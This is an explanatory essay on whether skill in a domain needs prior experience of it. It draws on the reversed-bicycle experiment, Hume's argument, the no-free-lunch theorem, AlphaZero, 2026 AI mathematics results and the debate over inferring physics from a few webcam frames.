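# Trial and Error: Does Intelligence in a Domain Require Prior Experience of It?

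## The question and the terms it turns on

An adult who hears the rules of chess for the first time can play a legal game that evening, though probably a bad one, but an adult who hears for the first time how to ride a bicycle will fall off at first, however good the explanation. People have long asked how far intelligence can replace experience, and in which practical matters. One version of the question is the philosophical debate between rationalism, which holds that people can know some things just by thinking, and empiricism, which holds that knowledge comes from observation. Psychologists, engineers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers also face the question in their work.

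Magnard, Macaulay and colleagues (2024), in *Initial development of skill with a reversed bicycle*, measured something close to the bicycle half of the contrast. They took 20 people who could already ride and gave them a bicycle with a reversing gear, so that turning the handlebar to the right sent the wheel to the left. The rule for riding it fits in one sentence: turn the handlebar away from the lean instead of into it. The experimenters explained the rule and demonstrated it. By the end of the first day nobody could ride the machine. The average distance, on a 20-metre track, was 1.5 metres before any practice and 14.2 metres after eight ten-minute sessions. Ten of the 20 managed the full track in at least one test by the eighth day, while five never reached the stage at which the others improved quickly. The rule was true and everyone knew it, but it left out most of what a rider has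 to do, which is to turn the bar by the right amount for the speed and the tilt, again and again, without stopping to think. (The riders also had an old habit to overcome, so the experiment is not a clean test of a complete beginner.)

Chess has no such physical requirement. A player can make a legal move just by naming it. The rules specify which moves are legal in every position, but they don't directly specify which moves are good.

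Much of the current dispute is about AI systems more capable than any that exist, and the two positions described here are at opposite ends of it. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008) that intelligence alone cannot solve practical problems, because working hypotheses depend on data that only experiments in the world can supply. He adds that many of those experiments take months or years, no matter how fast the experimenter thinks. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write on the dangers of advanced AI, argue in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* (If Anyone Builds It) that thought can replace many experiments, since a strong reasoner can find answers in old data or devise quicker tests. They accept that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for a result.

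### The basic terms

A *domain* is a set of tasks that share the same facts and rules, such as chess, surgery or rocket engines. The boundaries between domains are partly a matter of choice, and the choice affects the answer. The riders in the reversed bicycle experiment had years of experience in the domain if it includes all bicycles, but none if the reversed bicycle is a domain of its own.

People also disagree about how far apart domains are. *Distances between cognitive domains*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes two intuitions. Someone impressed that chess programs cannot play Go, and that the Go program AlphaGo cannot drive a car, will see domains as widely separated. Someone else may think that a mind able to design cars and write their software would need only minor changes to start proving theorems, and so see domains as close together, with one general competence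 at work in many of them.

*Experience* is the data a learner has received about a domain, through its own acts or from others' records. A *prior* is what the learner assumes or knows about the domain before receiving any data from it. The chess beginner therefore has some experience of chess, because the rules she heard are data that other people wrote down. In everyday speech, "experience" tends to have a narrower meaning, having done the thing oneself, and switching between the two senses causes a good deal of confusion. A learner with no prior and no data presumably could not do well at anything. The serious disagreement is over how much data a learner needs, of what kind, and whether the learner must gather it in person.

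Some priors come from evolution. According to the reference entry *general intelligence*, bees are born able to build hives and beavers are born with an instinct for building dams. Engineers build other priors into machines. Priors also come from earlier learning in other domains, which is a very large source for adult humans.

*Trial and error* is learning by acting, seeing whether the act succeeded, and changing the next act accordingly. All three parts are necessary. A person who watches cycling on television for years gains experience but makes no trials, while someone throwing darts in the dark makes many trials but cannot see where the darts land, and so cannot use one throw to correct the next.

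*Sample efficiency* is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. It varies widely even among people with the same instructions and equipment. Fifteen of the 20 riders on the reversed bicycle reached the stage of rapid improvement, anywhere from the first day to the eighth. Magnard and colleagues also tested the riders' working memory and mental flexibility, and found no correlation between those scores and progress on the bicycle. With only 20 riders, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that whatever makes someone quick at reasoning tasks also makes them quick at everything else.

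*Transfer* is the use in one domain of something learned in another. *Positive skill transfer in balance and speed control* reports that adults learning to cycle carried skills from a balance bike over to a pedal bike. A balance bike has no pedals, so the rider pushes it along with the feet and then glides. In an earlier phase, people who could already cycle averaged 3.24 metres per second in a 15-metre sprint on the balance bike, against 2.37 for people who could not. The researchers suggest that this was because cyclists glided, while the others tended to walk the bike along. A bicycle steadies itself best within a range of fairly high speeds, so the researchers taught the non-cyclists to glide fast. The sprint comparison alone would be weak evidence of transfer, since cyclists may simply be fitter. The training phase tests transfer more directly.

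An old skill can also do harm in a new setting. In the reversed-bicycle study, four of the five slowest learners began to lose their skill on an ordinary bicycle while making almost no progress on the reversed one. They needed more attempts to ride the ordinary bicycle on the ninth day than on the fifth.

### Skill already held and the ability to gain it

"Intelligent in a domain" can mean already skilled in it or able to become skilled in it quickly. *Limits to Learning*, a post that argues for the necessity of trial and error, relies on the first meaning when it treats knowledge as an inherent part of what people call intelligence. The entry *general intelligence* uses the second, describing a capacity, much larger in humans than in chimpanzees, to learn a great variety of domains that instinct does not cover.

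The AI researcher François Chollet gave the ability to gain skill an exact form in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He rates a learner by how efficiently it acquires skill over some range of tasks, relative to its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising from the one to the other situation it must face. For a single task and a single course of training, and without the weights in the full version, his formula comes to this:

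intelligence = (skill reached × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Chollet measures everything here except skill as an amount of information, using the lengths of computer programs. He starts from the shortest program that performs the task well enough.

- Generalisation difficulty is the share of that program still missing when one already has the shortest program that handles the training examples.
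- The prior is the share that the learner's starting state supplies.
- Experience is the share that the training data supply, counting only what is relevant and new to the learner, so that the hundredth repetition of a known fact adds nothing.

The full formula then averages over the tasks in the range and over the possible courses of training.

Suppose two people take up chess, each with a prior of 0.1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. One reaches a skill of 0.8 after experience worth 0.7, and so scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.5. The other reaches a skill of only 0.4, but after experience worth 0.1, and so scores 0.4 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.1) = 1. By this measure, the weaker player is twice as intelligent. A bee scores badly even though it builds its hive superbly, because nearly all its skill comes from its prior, which leaves little to generalise. Sample efficiency would miss this,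 since it counts the data a learner used but ignores the learner's prior.

In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, one speaker doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence comes down to efficient learning, but grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of it. That seems fair, and this report needs only the weaker claim. Efficient learning is also hard to measure in practice, because no general procedure can find the length of the shortest program for a task. Tests of real learners therefore need a stand-in, such as the action efficiency (how few moves a newcomer makes before it succeeds) that the ARC Prize Foundation scores in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

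Whether intelligence in a domain requires prior experience of it depends on which of the two meanings is intended. If intelligence means skill already held, the answer depends on the domain and on where the skill came from. The bee needs no experience of hives, the chess beginner needs someone else's account of the rules, and the cyclist needs time on a bicycle. If it means the ability to gain skill, the answer is no, almost by definition, because a person can have what it takes to learn surgery fast before ever seeing a scalpel. But that person still can't perform surgery without learning it, and learning takes experience. So a critic who insists that nobody is intelligent in a domain without knowledge of it, and an opponent who replies that intelligence needs no particular knowledge, can both be right. Their real disagreement can be over how small the experience term in Chollet's formula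 can get, in a given domain, for a learner who still ends up skilled.

### Own, borrowed and simulated trials

A learner's own trials take time and money, and sometimes cause injury. A borrowed trial is one that somebody else made, and whose result reaches the learner through a record, a lesson or an example to copy. *Limits to Learning* traces most human ability to borrowing. Children learn to count to a hundred early, for example, but it argues that nobody would invent this in a lifetime outside a culture that teaches it. It also describes Arctic explorers who starved because they didn't know what the Inuit knew about building igloos, hunting the local animals and making suitable clothing. The claim about counting is hard to test, and the Arctic case is firmer. An explorer who learns to build an igloo from an Inuit teacher may need few failures of his own, but the teacher's knowledge still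 came from earlier trials. A learner's short record of failure is therefore poor evidence that a domain can be learned without trials.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, distinguishes writing about a task from a record of the steps someone took in doing it. For example, there is plenty of strategy advice online for the card game Dominion. The language model Claude, which learned from large amounts of text, writes compellingly about the game, but Reed's impression is that it does not play well. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Computer code is his main exception, because the text programmers write is the work itself.

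Trials can also take place in a *simulation*, a computed model of a process that lets a learner run trials without touching the process itself. A chess player who thinks "if I take the knight, I lose the queen" is running a small simulation in their head. Such a trial is as good as one on the board because the rules of chess fully define the process. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, likewise learned Go by trial and error in simulation. It played an enormous number of quick games against itself inside a computer, and within days it surpassed what human players had built up over centuries.

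Outside such games, the model is someone's best guess at the process, and the trials are only as good as that guess. The same problem can arise even in a game. Reed spends weeks planning his turns before each session of Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours, and finds that his plan has almost no predictive value five minutes in. He has the rulebook while he plans, but he can't simulate the other players, whose alliances and ambitions aren't in it.

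Whose trial it is and where it happens are separate matters, so a single achievement can draw on every combination of the two. *Limits to Learning* credits the first crewed Moon landing to practice, although it can look like a triumph of thought because no earlier crew had tried and failed to land. The astronauts had trained exhaustively in simulators and experimental vehicles, sometimes with fatal results, and the engineers had the money to fail at building rockets until they had the data to build good ones.

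## What can be known about a subject before any experience of it

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagines Adam, the first man, with perfect reasoning but no experience. Adam can see that water is clear and runs freely, but Hume holds that he could not infer from this that it would suffocate him, or from the light and warmth of a fire that it would consume him.

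### Hume's argument

Hume reaches this verdict from three premises, all in the section called *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*:

1. Everything people can reason about is either a relation of ideas or a matter of fact.
2. Only cause and effect can take a person from what they now see or remember to other matters of fact.
3. People learn which causes have which effects from experience alone, never by reasoning in advance.

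It follows that reasoning without any experience tells nobody anything about what exists or what will happen.

Hume's examples of relations of ideas come from mathematics. Anyone can discover by thinking that three times five is half of thirty, whether or not fifteen of anything exists. The opposite of a matter of fact, however, never contradicts itself. "The sun will not rise tomorrow" is presumably false, but it makes sense, so no proof can rule it out.

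Geometry is the hard case for this division. To Hume's contemporaries, Euclid's theorems seemed to be knowledge of real space reached by thought alone. Mathematicians later built consistent geometries in which the angles of a triangle do not add up to 180 degrees, and Einstein's theory of gravity uses one of them. Thought alone can establish that Euclid's theorems follow from his axioms, but whether those axioms fit actual space is a matter of fact. The division still holds, but thought alone can establish less than people once believed.

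Hume's claim that all reasoning about matters of fact rests on cause and effect is probably too narrow. It fits his example of a man who believes his friend is in France because he has had a letter from him. But a doctor may predict the course of an illness from a symptom without any idea of what causes either. Hume allows for some such cases, since he counts inferences between two effects of one cause, such as the heat and light of a fire. Even if other inferences rest only on correlation, finding a correlation requires data, so they still depend on experience.

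The argument depends mostly on the premise that causal knowledge comes only from experience. Hume argues that an effect is a separate event from its cause, so even the closest study of the cause will not reveal the effect. When one billiard ball rolls towards another, both might stop dead, or the first might bounce straight back or leap off in any direction, and none of these outcomes is contradictory. Most people feel that they would have guessed what actually happens even without experience. Hume attributes this feeling to habit, which is so strong in familiar cases that people don't notice it.

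### Familiar parts and inborn knowledge

Hume's wording leaves more room than his example suggests. He says that the object must be entirely new to the observer, and few objects are. Suppose that Adam has been alive for a day. He has held his breath and found that he soon can't bear it. He has also pushed an empty gourd under water and watched the air bubble out as the water came in. He can now work out that staying under water is dangerous, without drowning or watching anyone drown. (He might still wonder whether water would do instead of air, as it seems to for fish. One careful sniff would tell him.)

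Hume does not object to reasoning of this kind. He thinks human reason can at most bring many particular effects under a few general causes, using analogy, experience and observation. He says that a man with no natural philosophy would never discover that two smooth slabs of marble are hard to pull straight apart but slide sideways easily. Someone who had learned about air pressure from pumps and barometers could make a good guess without touching any marble. Hume's argument gives no measure of how much a reasoner could learn from a very small amount of experience, such as the sight of one falling apple.

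Another objection is that Adam is unrealistic, because no animal starts life with reason and nothing else. The psychologists Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk tested newborn animals in *The "Visual Cliff"* (1960). They placed a patterned surface directly under one half of a sheet of glass and the same pattern well below the other half, so that one side looked like a drop. Chicks less than a day old never stepped onto the side that looked deep. Neither did newborn goats and lambs, tested as soon as they could stand. Most of the human infants also refused to crawl across the apparent drop, but the youngest was six months old and could have learned caution by then. Later studies tied babies' caution to how long they had been crawling.

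The chicks are the better evidence, since they had had almost no chance to fall. Their behaviour refutes Hume if he means that every creature must gather its own data about every danger. It doesn't refute his claim about reasoning, because a chick doesn't deduce anything about ledges, and later in the *Enquiry* he grants that animals owe much of their knowledge to instinct. A chick hatches with a useful prior, which natural selection supplied because birds that walked off ledges left fewer descendants. That process resembles trial and error without a learner, and a great many birds died in it, so the chick is a poor precedent for replacing trials with thought. Selection also prepares animals only for what their ancestors encountered, so it hasn't given people inborn knowledge of rocket engines.

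Immanuel Kant, whose *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) was partly a reply to Hume, held that the mind brings a much more general principle to experience, that every event has a cause. In his view nobody could learn this from experience, because a person without it could not tell a sequence of events from a jumble of impressions. If Kant is right, Adam knows before he touches the water that whatever happens next will follow some rule, but he doesn't know which one. Kant agreed that people have to learn particular causal laws from experience, so Adam could not work out from the general principle alone that water can drown him.

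### Why data alone are not enough

Hume then raises a second problem, this one for people who trust experience. Someone who has found bread nourishing expects the next loaf to nourish them too, but this inference assumes that the future will resemble the past. No proof can establish that assumption, because something could, without contradiction, fall from the clouds and look just like snow but taste of salt or burn like fire. Past success can't establish it either, since anyone who argues that the assumption will hold because it always has is already relying on it.

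The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert gave this difficulty a mathematical form in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), with a result usually called the no-free-lunch theorem. In its simplest version, two learners receive the same correct data and are scored only on cases not in the data. The two learners get the same average score, whatever their methods, when the average is taken over every rule the world might follow and each rule counts equally.

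A small example shows why. Suppose that eight kinds of berry differ in three ways: red or black, large or small, smooth or hairy. A rule labels each kind edible or poisonous, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A forager already knows that all four red kinds are poisonous and that the two black kinds she has tried are edible. That leaves two black kinds and four hypotheses (a *hypothesis* is a candidate account of how a domain works, which data can support or rule out). The table gives the number of correct answers, out of two, for three ways of guessing.

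| Truth about the two unseen kinds | Go by colour: guess edible, edible | Expect the pattern to break: guess poisonous, poisonous | Mix: guess edible, poisonous |
|---|---|---|---|
| edible, edible | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| edible, poisonous | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| poisonous, edible | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| poisonous, poisonous | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each unseen kind is edible under exactly two of the four hypotheses, so any guess about it is right half the time, and two guesses give one right answer on average. The forager's six observations have not helped her with the remaining kinds. A seventh would not help with the last kind either, since every learner would still have an even chance of guessing it correctly.

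The usual reply is that some rules are more common than others in the actual world. Related plants tend to share their poisons, for example, whereas most of the 256 rules look as random as eight coin tosses. Suppose that in cases like the forager's, both remaining kinds are edible 70% of the time, and each of the other three outcomes occurs 10% of the time. A forager who goes by colour now gets 1.6 answers right on average, one who expects the pattern to break gets 0.4, and one who mixes still gets 1. The same data are now useful to the forager who goes by colour because her prior suits the world she lives in.

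Hume would ask how anyone knows that the world will keep following simple rules, and it is hard to answer him without circular reasoning. But the practical dispute doesn't depend on an answer, because both sides assume that nature is regular. Kelly thinks that intelligence must wait for experiments, while Yudkowsky and Soares think that it can skip many of them. They disagree about how much a good prior makes it possible to learn from a given amount of data.

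The theorem is also a bad argument that trials are necessary, because it applies equally to every learner. Engineers with forty years of practice often foresee the result of an act they have never tried. If the theorem ruled out such foresight for a *superintelligence*, a hypothetical system far better than any human at nearly all thinking tasks, it would rule it out for those engineers too.

### Games with complete rules

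Hume's argument was about matters of fact. It doesn't cover the best move in a chess position, which in principle follows from the rules, although they don't state it. Programmers have worked out the answer completely for positions with seven pieces or fewer. Without playing any games, their programs work backwards from the checkmates, marking each earlier position as won, drawn or lost according to the positions it can lead to. The full game has far too many positions for this method, so a player needs a way to find good moves with less computation.

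AlphaZero, a program that the AI company DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go through self-play, the method AlphaGo Zero had already used for Go. David Silver and colleagues described the final version in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018). DeepMind gave the program the rules of each game but no human games to learn from. It started with a neural network, in effect a very large adjustable formula, with random settings. For any position, the network produced a probability for each move and a forecast of the game's result.

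To choose a move during training, the program used the network to run 800 short explorations of how the game might continue, then picked among the moves these explorations favoured. After the game, it adjusted the network to bring its forecasts closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to the choices the explorations had favoured. The improved network then guided better explorations, which gave better material for the next adjustment.

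AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, 24 million games of shogi in twelve hours and 140 million games of Go in thirteen days. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. Within about four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger at chess than Stockfish, one of the best chess programs of the time. Once trained, it played a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155, losing six and drawing the rest.

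AlphaZero's learning seems better described as trial and error than as learning without it. The program made moves, registered whether they had led to a win, and changed its later moves accordingly. This explains where its skill came from, since with only the rules and no games to learn from, it would have played at random. There is still a case for calling this learning without trial and error, because AlphaZero received no outside information after the rules, and all 44 million chess games were consequences of what it had at the start. In Hume's terms, it discovered relations of ideas by the operation of thought.

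Chess moves can be calculated from the rules alone by working backward from checkmates, so playing games isn't logically necessary. AlphaZero needed its 44 million games because playing them takes far less computation than working through every position. Those games were good enough because simulated chess is real chess. AlphaZero is therefore a counterexample to the claim that skill always needs data from the world. It is a much weaker precedent for surgery or rocket engines, where nobody can write down the complete rules.

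### AI mathematics in late 2026

Mathematics is a far larger domain of the same kind, since whether a theorem follows from its axioms doesn't depend on any observation. AI systems have recently become very good at it. The research institute Epoch AI tests them on a set of problems called FrontierMath, whose hardest level is Tier 4. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best score on its 50 problems was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two sets differ, but the corrections can hardly account for most of the gap between the scores.

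OpenAI has also published results on problems that nobody had solved. On 8 September 2026 it released a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time, and the proof's answer is that it can. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, the company first set nearly 100 AI agents to work for about 50 hours on the related Euler equations. It then set roughly 10,000 on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, during which they exchanged 2.7 million messages. If every agent ran throughout, that is about a century of continuous work for one. (The proof is about the equations. Whether real water ever comes near such a breakdown remains a matter of fact.)

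Another AI model then spent 17 hours writing the result in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct but found it very hard to learn from.

The Lean version supports the theorem but not necessarily the written argument for it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the two differ. At one point the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the Lean code uses five. They take no position on whether the written proof is right, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. To explain how a Lean proof can differ from the written one, they gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 with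 a proof that used the wrong factors, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for that argument in Lean. The model returned a valid proof with the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so checking the Lean code did not reveal the error in the original argument.

A much larger release followed on 6 October, with 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, or roughly eleven for each group of results. The company withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that it also revised 14 others.

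Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. Publishing them would also help with the question of trial and error, because a list of successes gives little idea of how many attempts were needed.

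OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* lists a proof of the Kakeya conjecture (a problem about turning a needle within the smallest possible space) in every dimension, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (a conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems), and a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four known forces, has a sound mathematical definition. Independent examination of the Exponential Time Hypothesis result was still under way the day after the announcement, according to *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026).

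Lean could check whether OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof was valid, but people had to judge whether it proved the right thing. A committee of five physicists examined the claim. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, and they released the company's remaining material without assessing it. Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official statement of the prize problem excludes this kind of existence proof unless it comes with further properties of the theory. The committee's statement does not address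 that point.

Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes an OpenAI preprint of 24 November on the speed of matrix multiplication. Two outside researchers noticed that one of its intermediate steps was a result about the size of computer circuits that specialists had sought since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not drawn attention to the result, and nobody had yet confirmed it.

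None of this required a laboratory, though at least the Navier–Stokes proof clearly took a great deal of search. But AlphaZero started from the rules alone, while OpenAI's models were trained on a large amount of human mathematics before they tried anything. In this report's terms, they had extensive experience of the domain, nearly all of it borrowed from people. Some of that borrowed work was close to the final result, and NPR reports that human mathematicians were already closing in on Navier–Stokes. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that some of those working on related results had also used OpenAI's own tools on unpublished drafts. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents looked at that private data. At first it said it could not rule out that de-identified data from such use may have helped improve its models, but there is no evidence that the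 drafts were used to train the model that found the proof.

The Yang–Mills proof relies more clearly on earlier work. It builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. The other half of the problem, the mass gap, is to prove that the theory predicts no massless particles. Witten knows of no comparable work for a model to build on there, and he guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If an AI system finds one soon, it will be harder to credit such results mainly to what the models had read.

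## How much can be inferred from very little data

Hume's argument leaves open how much a very good reasoner could learn from a little experience. Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story that includes an argument, contains one of the boldest claims about this.

### The third frame of a falling apple

In the story, the average IQ is 140, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change. Each second, one star becomes either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. Astronomers record the changes as bits. (A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely.) The changes stop after about a month and a half, when the astronomers have 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than most phone photographs take up.

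The bits form a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows, with 32 bits in each cell, and neighbouring cells tend to be alike. After years of work, two theories remain, that the grid is a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, or that it records a cellular automaton, a pattern that develops step by step under a simple rule. Another grid arrives ten years later. It fits small movements of the objects but not the next step of any leading automaton, so the physicists settle on the first theory. The third grid shows how those movements are changing, and they have to revise their laws. By the fifth grid, their predictions are almost exactly right.

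Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein made very poor use of his data. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would "invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher. (General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, in which matter curves space and time and falling objects follow the curves.) The story isn't evidence for this claim, since Yudkowsky made up both the message and its solution, but it helps readers imagine what a mind might do with half a megabyte of data and decades to think between pictures.

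Three frames are the fewest that can show acceleration. Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames a second and the apple starts to fall at the first. It drops 5.4 millimetres by the second frame and another 16.3 by the third, so it has sped up. Testing whether it speeds up at a constant rate takes at least a fourth frame, because any three positions fit some constant acceleration.

People who argue about Yudkowsky's claim often confuse listing a theory as a possibility with believing it. A reasoner that went through every short set of equations would list general relativity before it saw any apple. The computational physicist who writes as titotal similarly points out that a monkey at a typewriter could produce Newton's equations without deducing anything. Believing a theory means giving it more probability than its rivals. Yudkowsky's claim lies between the two, since he expects general relativity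 to be under direct consideration but perhaps not the most probable theory.

In probability theory, the odds between two theories after seeing some data are the earlier odds multiplied by how much better one theory predicted the data than the other. Suppose that a reasoner starts with odds of a million to one for Newton over Einstein, then sees three webcam frames of an apple falling one metre. Once each theory has the right value for the local strength of gravity, their predictions differ by about one part in 10¹⁶, and a webcam resolves perhaps one part in a thousand. Both theories therefore predict the frames equally well, and the odds would still be a million to one after three million frames. The frames can rule out theories in which the apple floats or drifts sideways, but that helps Newton and Einstein equally.

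### A perfect predictor and its limits

With data like these, the starting odds matter a great deal. Yudkowsky's standard for them is *Solomonoff induction*, a mathematical ideal of prediction that Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. Every hypothesis in it is a computer program that generates data. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The method drops programs that the data contradict and lets the rest vote on what comes next, in proportion to their weights. (The programs follow a format in which none is the beginning of another, and this keeps the total weight from exceeding one.)

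Suppose that only three programs fit the data so far, with lengths of 10, 12 and 15 bits. Their weights are in the proportion 32 to 8 to 1, or about 78%, 20% and 2% of the total. If the next observation contradicts only the 10-bit program, the 12-bit program's share rises to 89%. The method never discards a program for being long, but a long program gets most of the weight only after the data contradict the shorter ones.

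Solomonoff also proved how well the method would do. At each step it gives a probability that the next bit is a 1, and the process that really generates the data has its own probability for that. Take the difference between the two, square it, and add up the squares over all future steps. The expected total is at most

(ln 2 ÷ 2) × K ≈ 0.347 × K

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true process. If K is 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte, the total is at most about 2,770. An error of one half adds a quarter to the total, so the method can expect to make at most about 11,000 errors that large, however long it runs.

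When the true process involves no chance, a simpler version of the result has a short proof. The true program starts with a weight of 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰ and never loses it. Whenever the method gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less, at least half of the remaining weight is on other predictions and is eliminated. The total weight starts at one or less and can't fall below the true program's share, so it can halve at most 8,000 times, and the method can make at most 8,000 such mistakes.

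These numbers make Yudkowsky's optimism easier to understand. A small webcam picture of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, has about 7.4 million bits, more than 900 times K. He accepts that there is a limit, since one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But he objects that people assume the limit must be close to what humans manage.

The bound limits errors in prediction, but a learner can predict well with the wrong theory. If two programs produce the same frames, their relative weights will never change. The bound also doesn't restrict when errors occur, so a reasoner could make perfect predictions about apples for years, then be wrong about the planets, and still stay within the bound.

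Nobody can build the method either, because no computer can work out the votes exactly. Some programs run forever without producing the next bit, and no general procedure can identify all of them in advance. A real machine would have to stop programs that take too long, so it might miss a theory that is short to state but slow to calculate with.

K also depends on the programming language. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other if the programmer adds a translator, so the two values of K differ by at most the translator's length, which may be large. With a translator of 10,000 bits, a K of 8,000 in one language could be 18,000 in another, and the bound would rise from 2,770 to about 6,240. A language could even include general relativity as a built-in command. Choosing a language therefore amounts to choosing a prior, and under the no-free-lunch theorem there is no reason to expect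 one choice to suit every possible world.

### What a webcam would miss

titotal takes Yudkowsky's claim in a stronger sense than he strictly gave it. On this reading, three frames would put Newton's law near the top of the list, and a single frame of an apple with one of a blade of grass would make general relativity fairly probable. titotal grants that the earliest frames would teach the superintelligence a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two pictures, points near the middle of the red patch move further than points near its edge, and some marks vanish on one side while others appear on the opposite side. A solid object turning in three dimensions would explain all of that.

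After this, new frames quickly become less informative, because each mostly repeats the one before. Once twenty frames have shown a steady acceleration, the next adds very little. So the number of raw bits is a poor guide to how much there is to learn. titotal points out that a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on is hardly more informative than a toy one.

titotal's other main objection is that most of what matters in physics is invisible until someone isolates it. If Newton is right, two apples attract each other as well as falling. For apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, the force is

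6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

and dividing by the mass of an apple gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. titotal's post has 2 × 10⁻¹² for both, so its acceleration is about thirteen times too small. On the corrected figure, each apple would move 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds instead of a tenth of a nanometre, and with nothing else acting on them they would meet after about 30 hours instead of five days. The conclusion survives easily. If one pixel covers a millimetre, the movement in ten seconds is about a millionth of a pixel, and by titotal's estimate of a gentle breeze, the air pushes on each apple some seven billion times as hard.

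Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between metal balls in 1798. He needed balls of about 160 kilograms, a rod hanging from a wire that twisted under tiny forces, and an enclosure to keep out draughts, conditions that leaving a webcam running does not create.

Simpler explanations than Newton's also fit the video. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be in a spaceship that is accelerating upwards. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body some 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in the picture. To check that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the superintelligence would have to detect it weakening with height, but over a drop of one metre gravity changes by only about one part in three million.

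titotal ends with a trick. The apple and the grass shown in the post are computer graphics, and neither program included Newton's gravity or Einstein's. So a superintelligence that confidently deduced general relativity from those pictures would have been wrong about how the objects in them came to look that way.

### How long the true program is

Commenters on the post objected that titotal had assumed Newton's theory was the simpler one. Solomonoff's weights depend only on the length of a law's statement, not on how much calculation it takes to use. The equations of general relativity fit on one line for someone who already has the mathematics of curved spaces. Newton's look shorter partly because people treat flat space as needing no description. titotal replied that Newton's equations do need far fewer symbols, and that for an apple in a room one could drop both theories and use a constant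 downward force.

I would not call the ordering of the two theories obvious, but the constant force is a serious problem for the stronger claim, because it is shorter than either theory and fits the frames just as well. One commenter, who was deliberately not defending the claim about three frames, also agreed that general relativity looks much more natural to someone with good evidence for special relativity. Three pictures of an apple provide no good evidence for special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory in which light has the same speed for every observer in steady motion.

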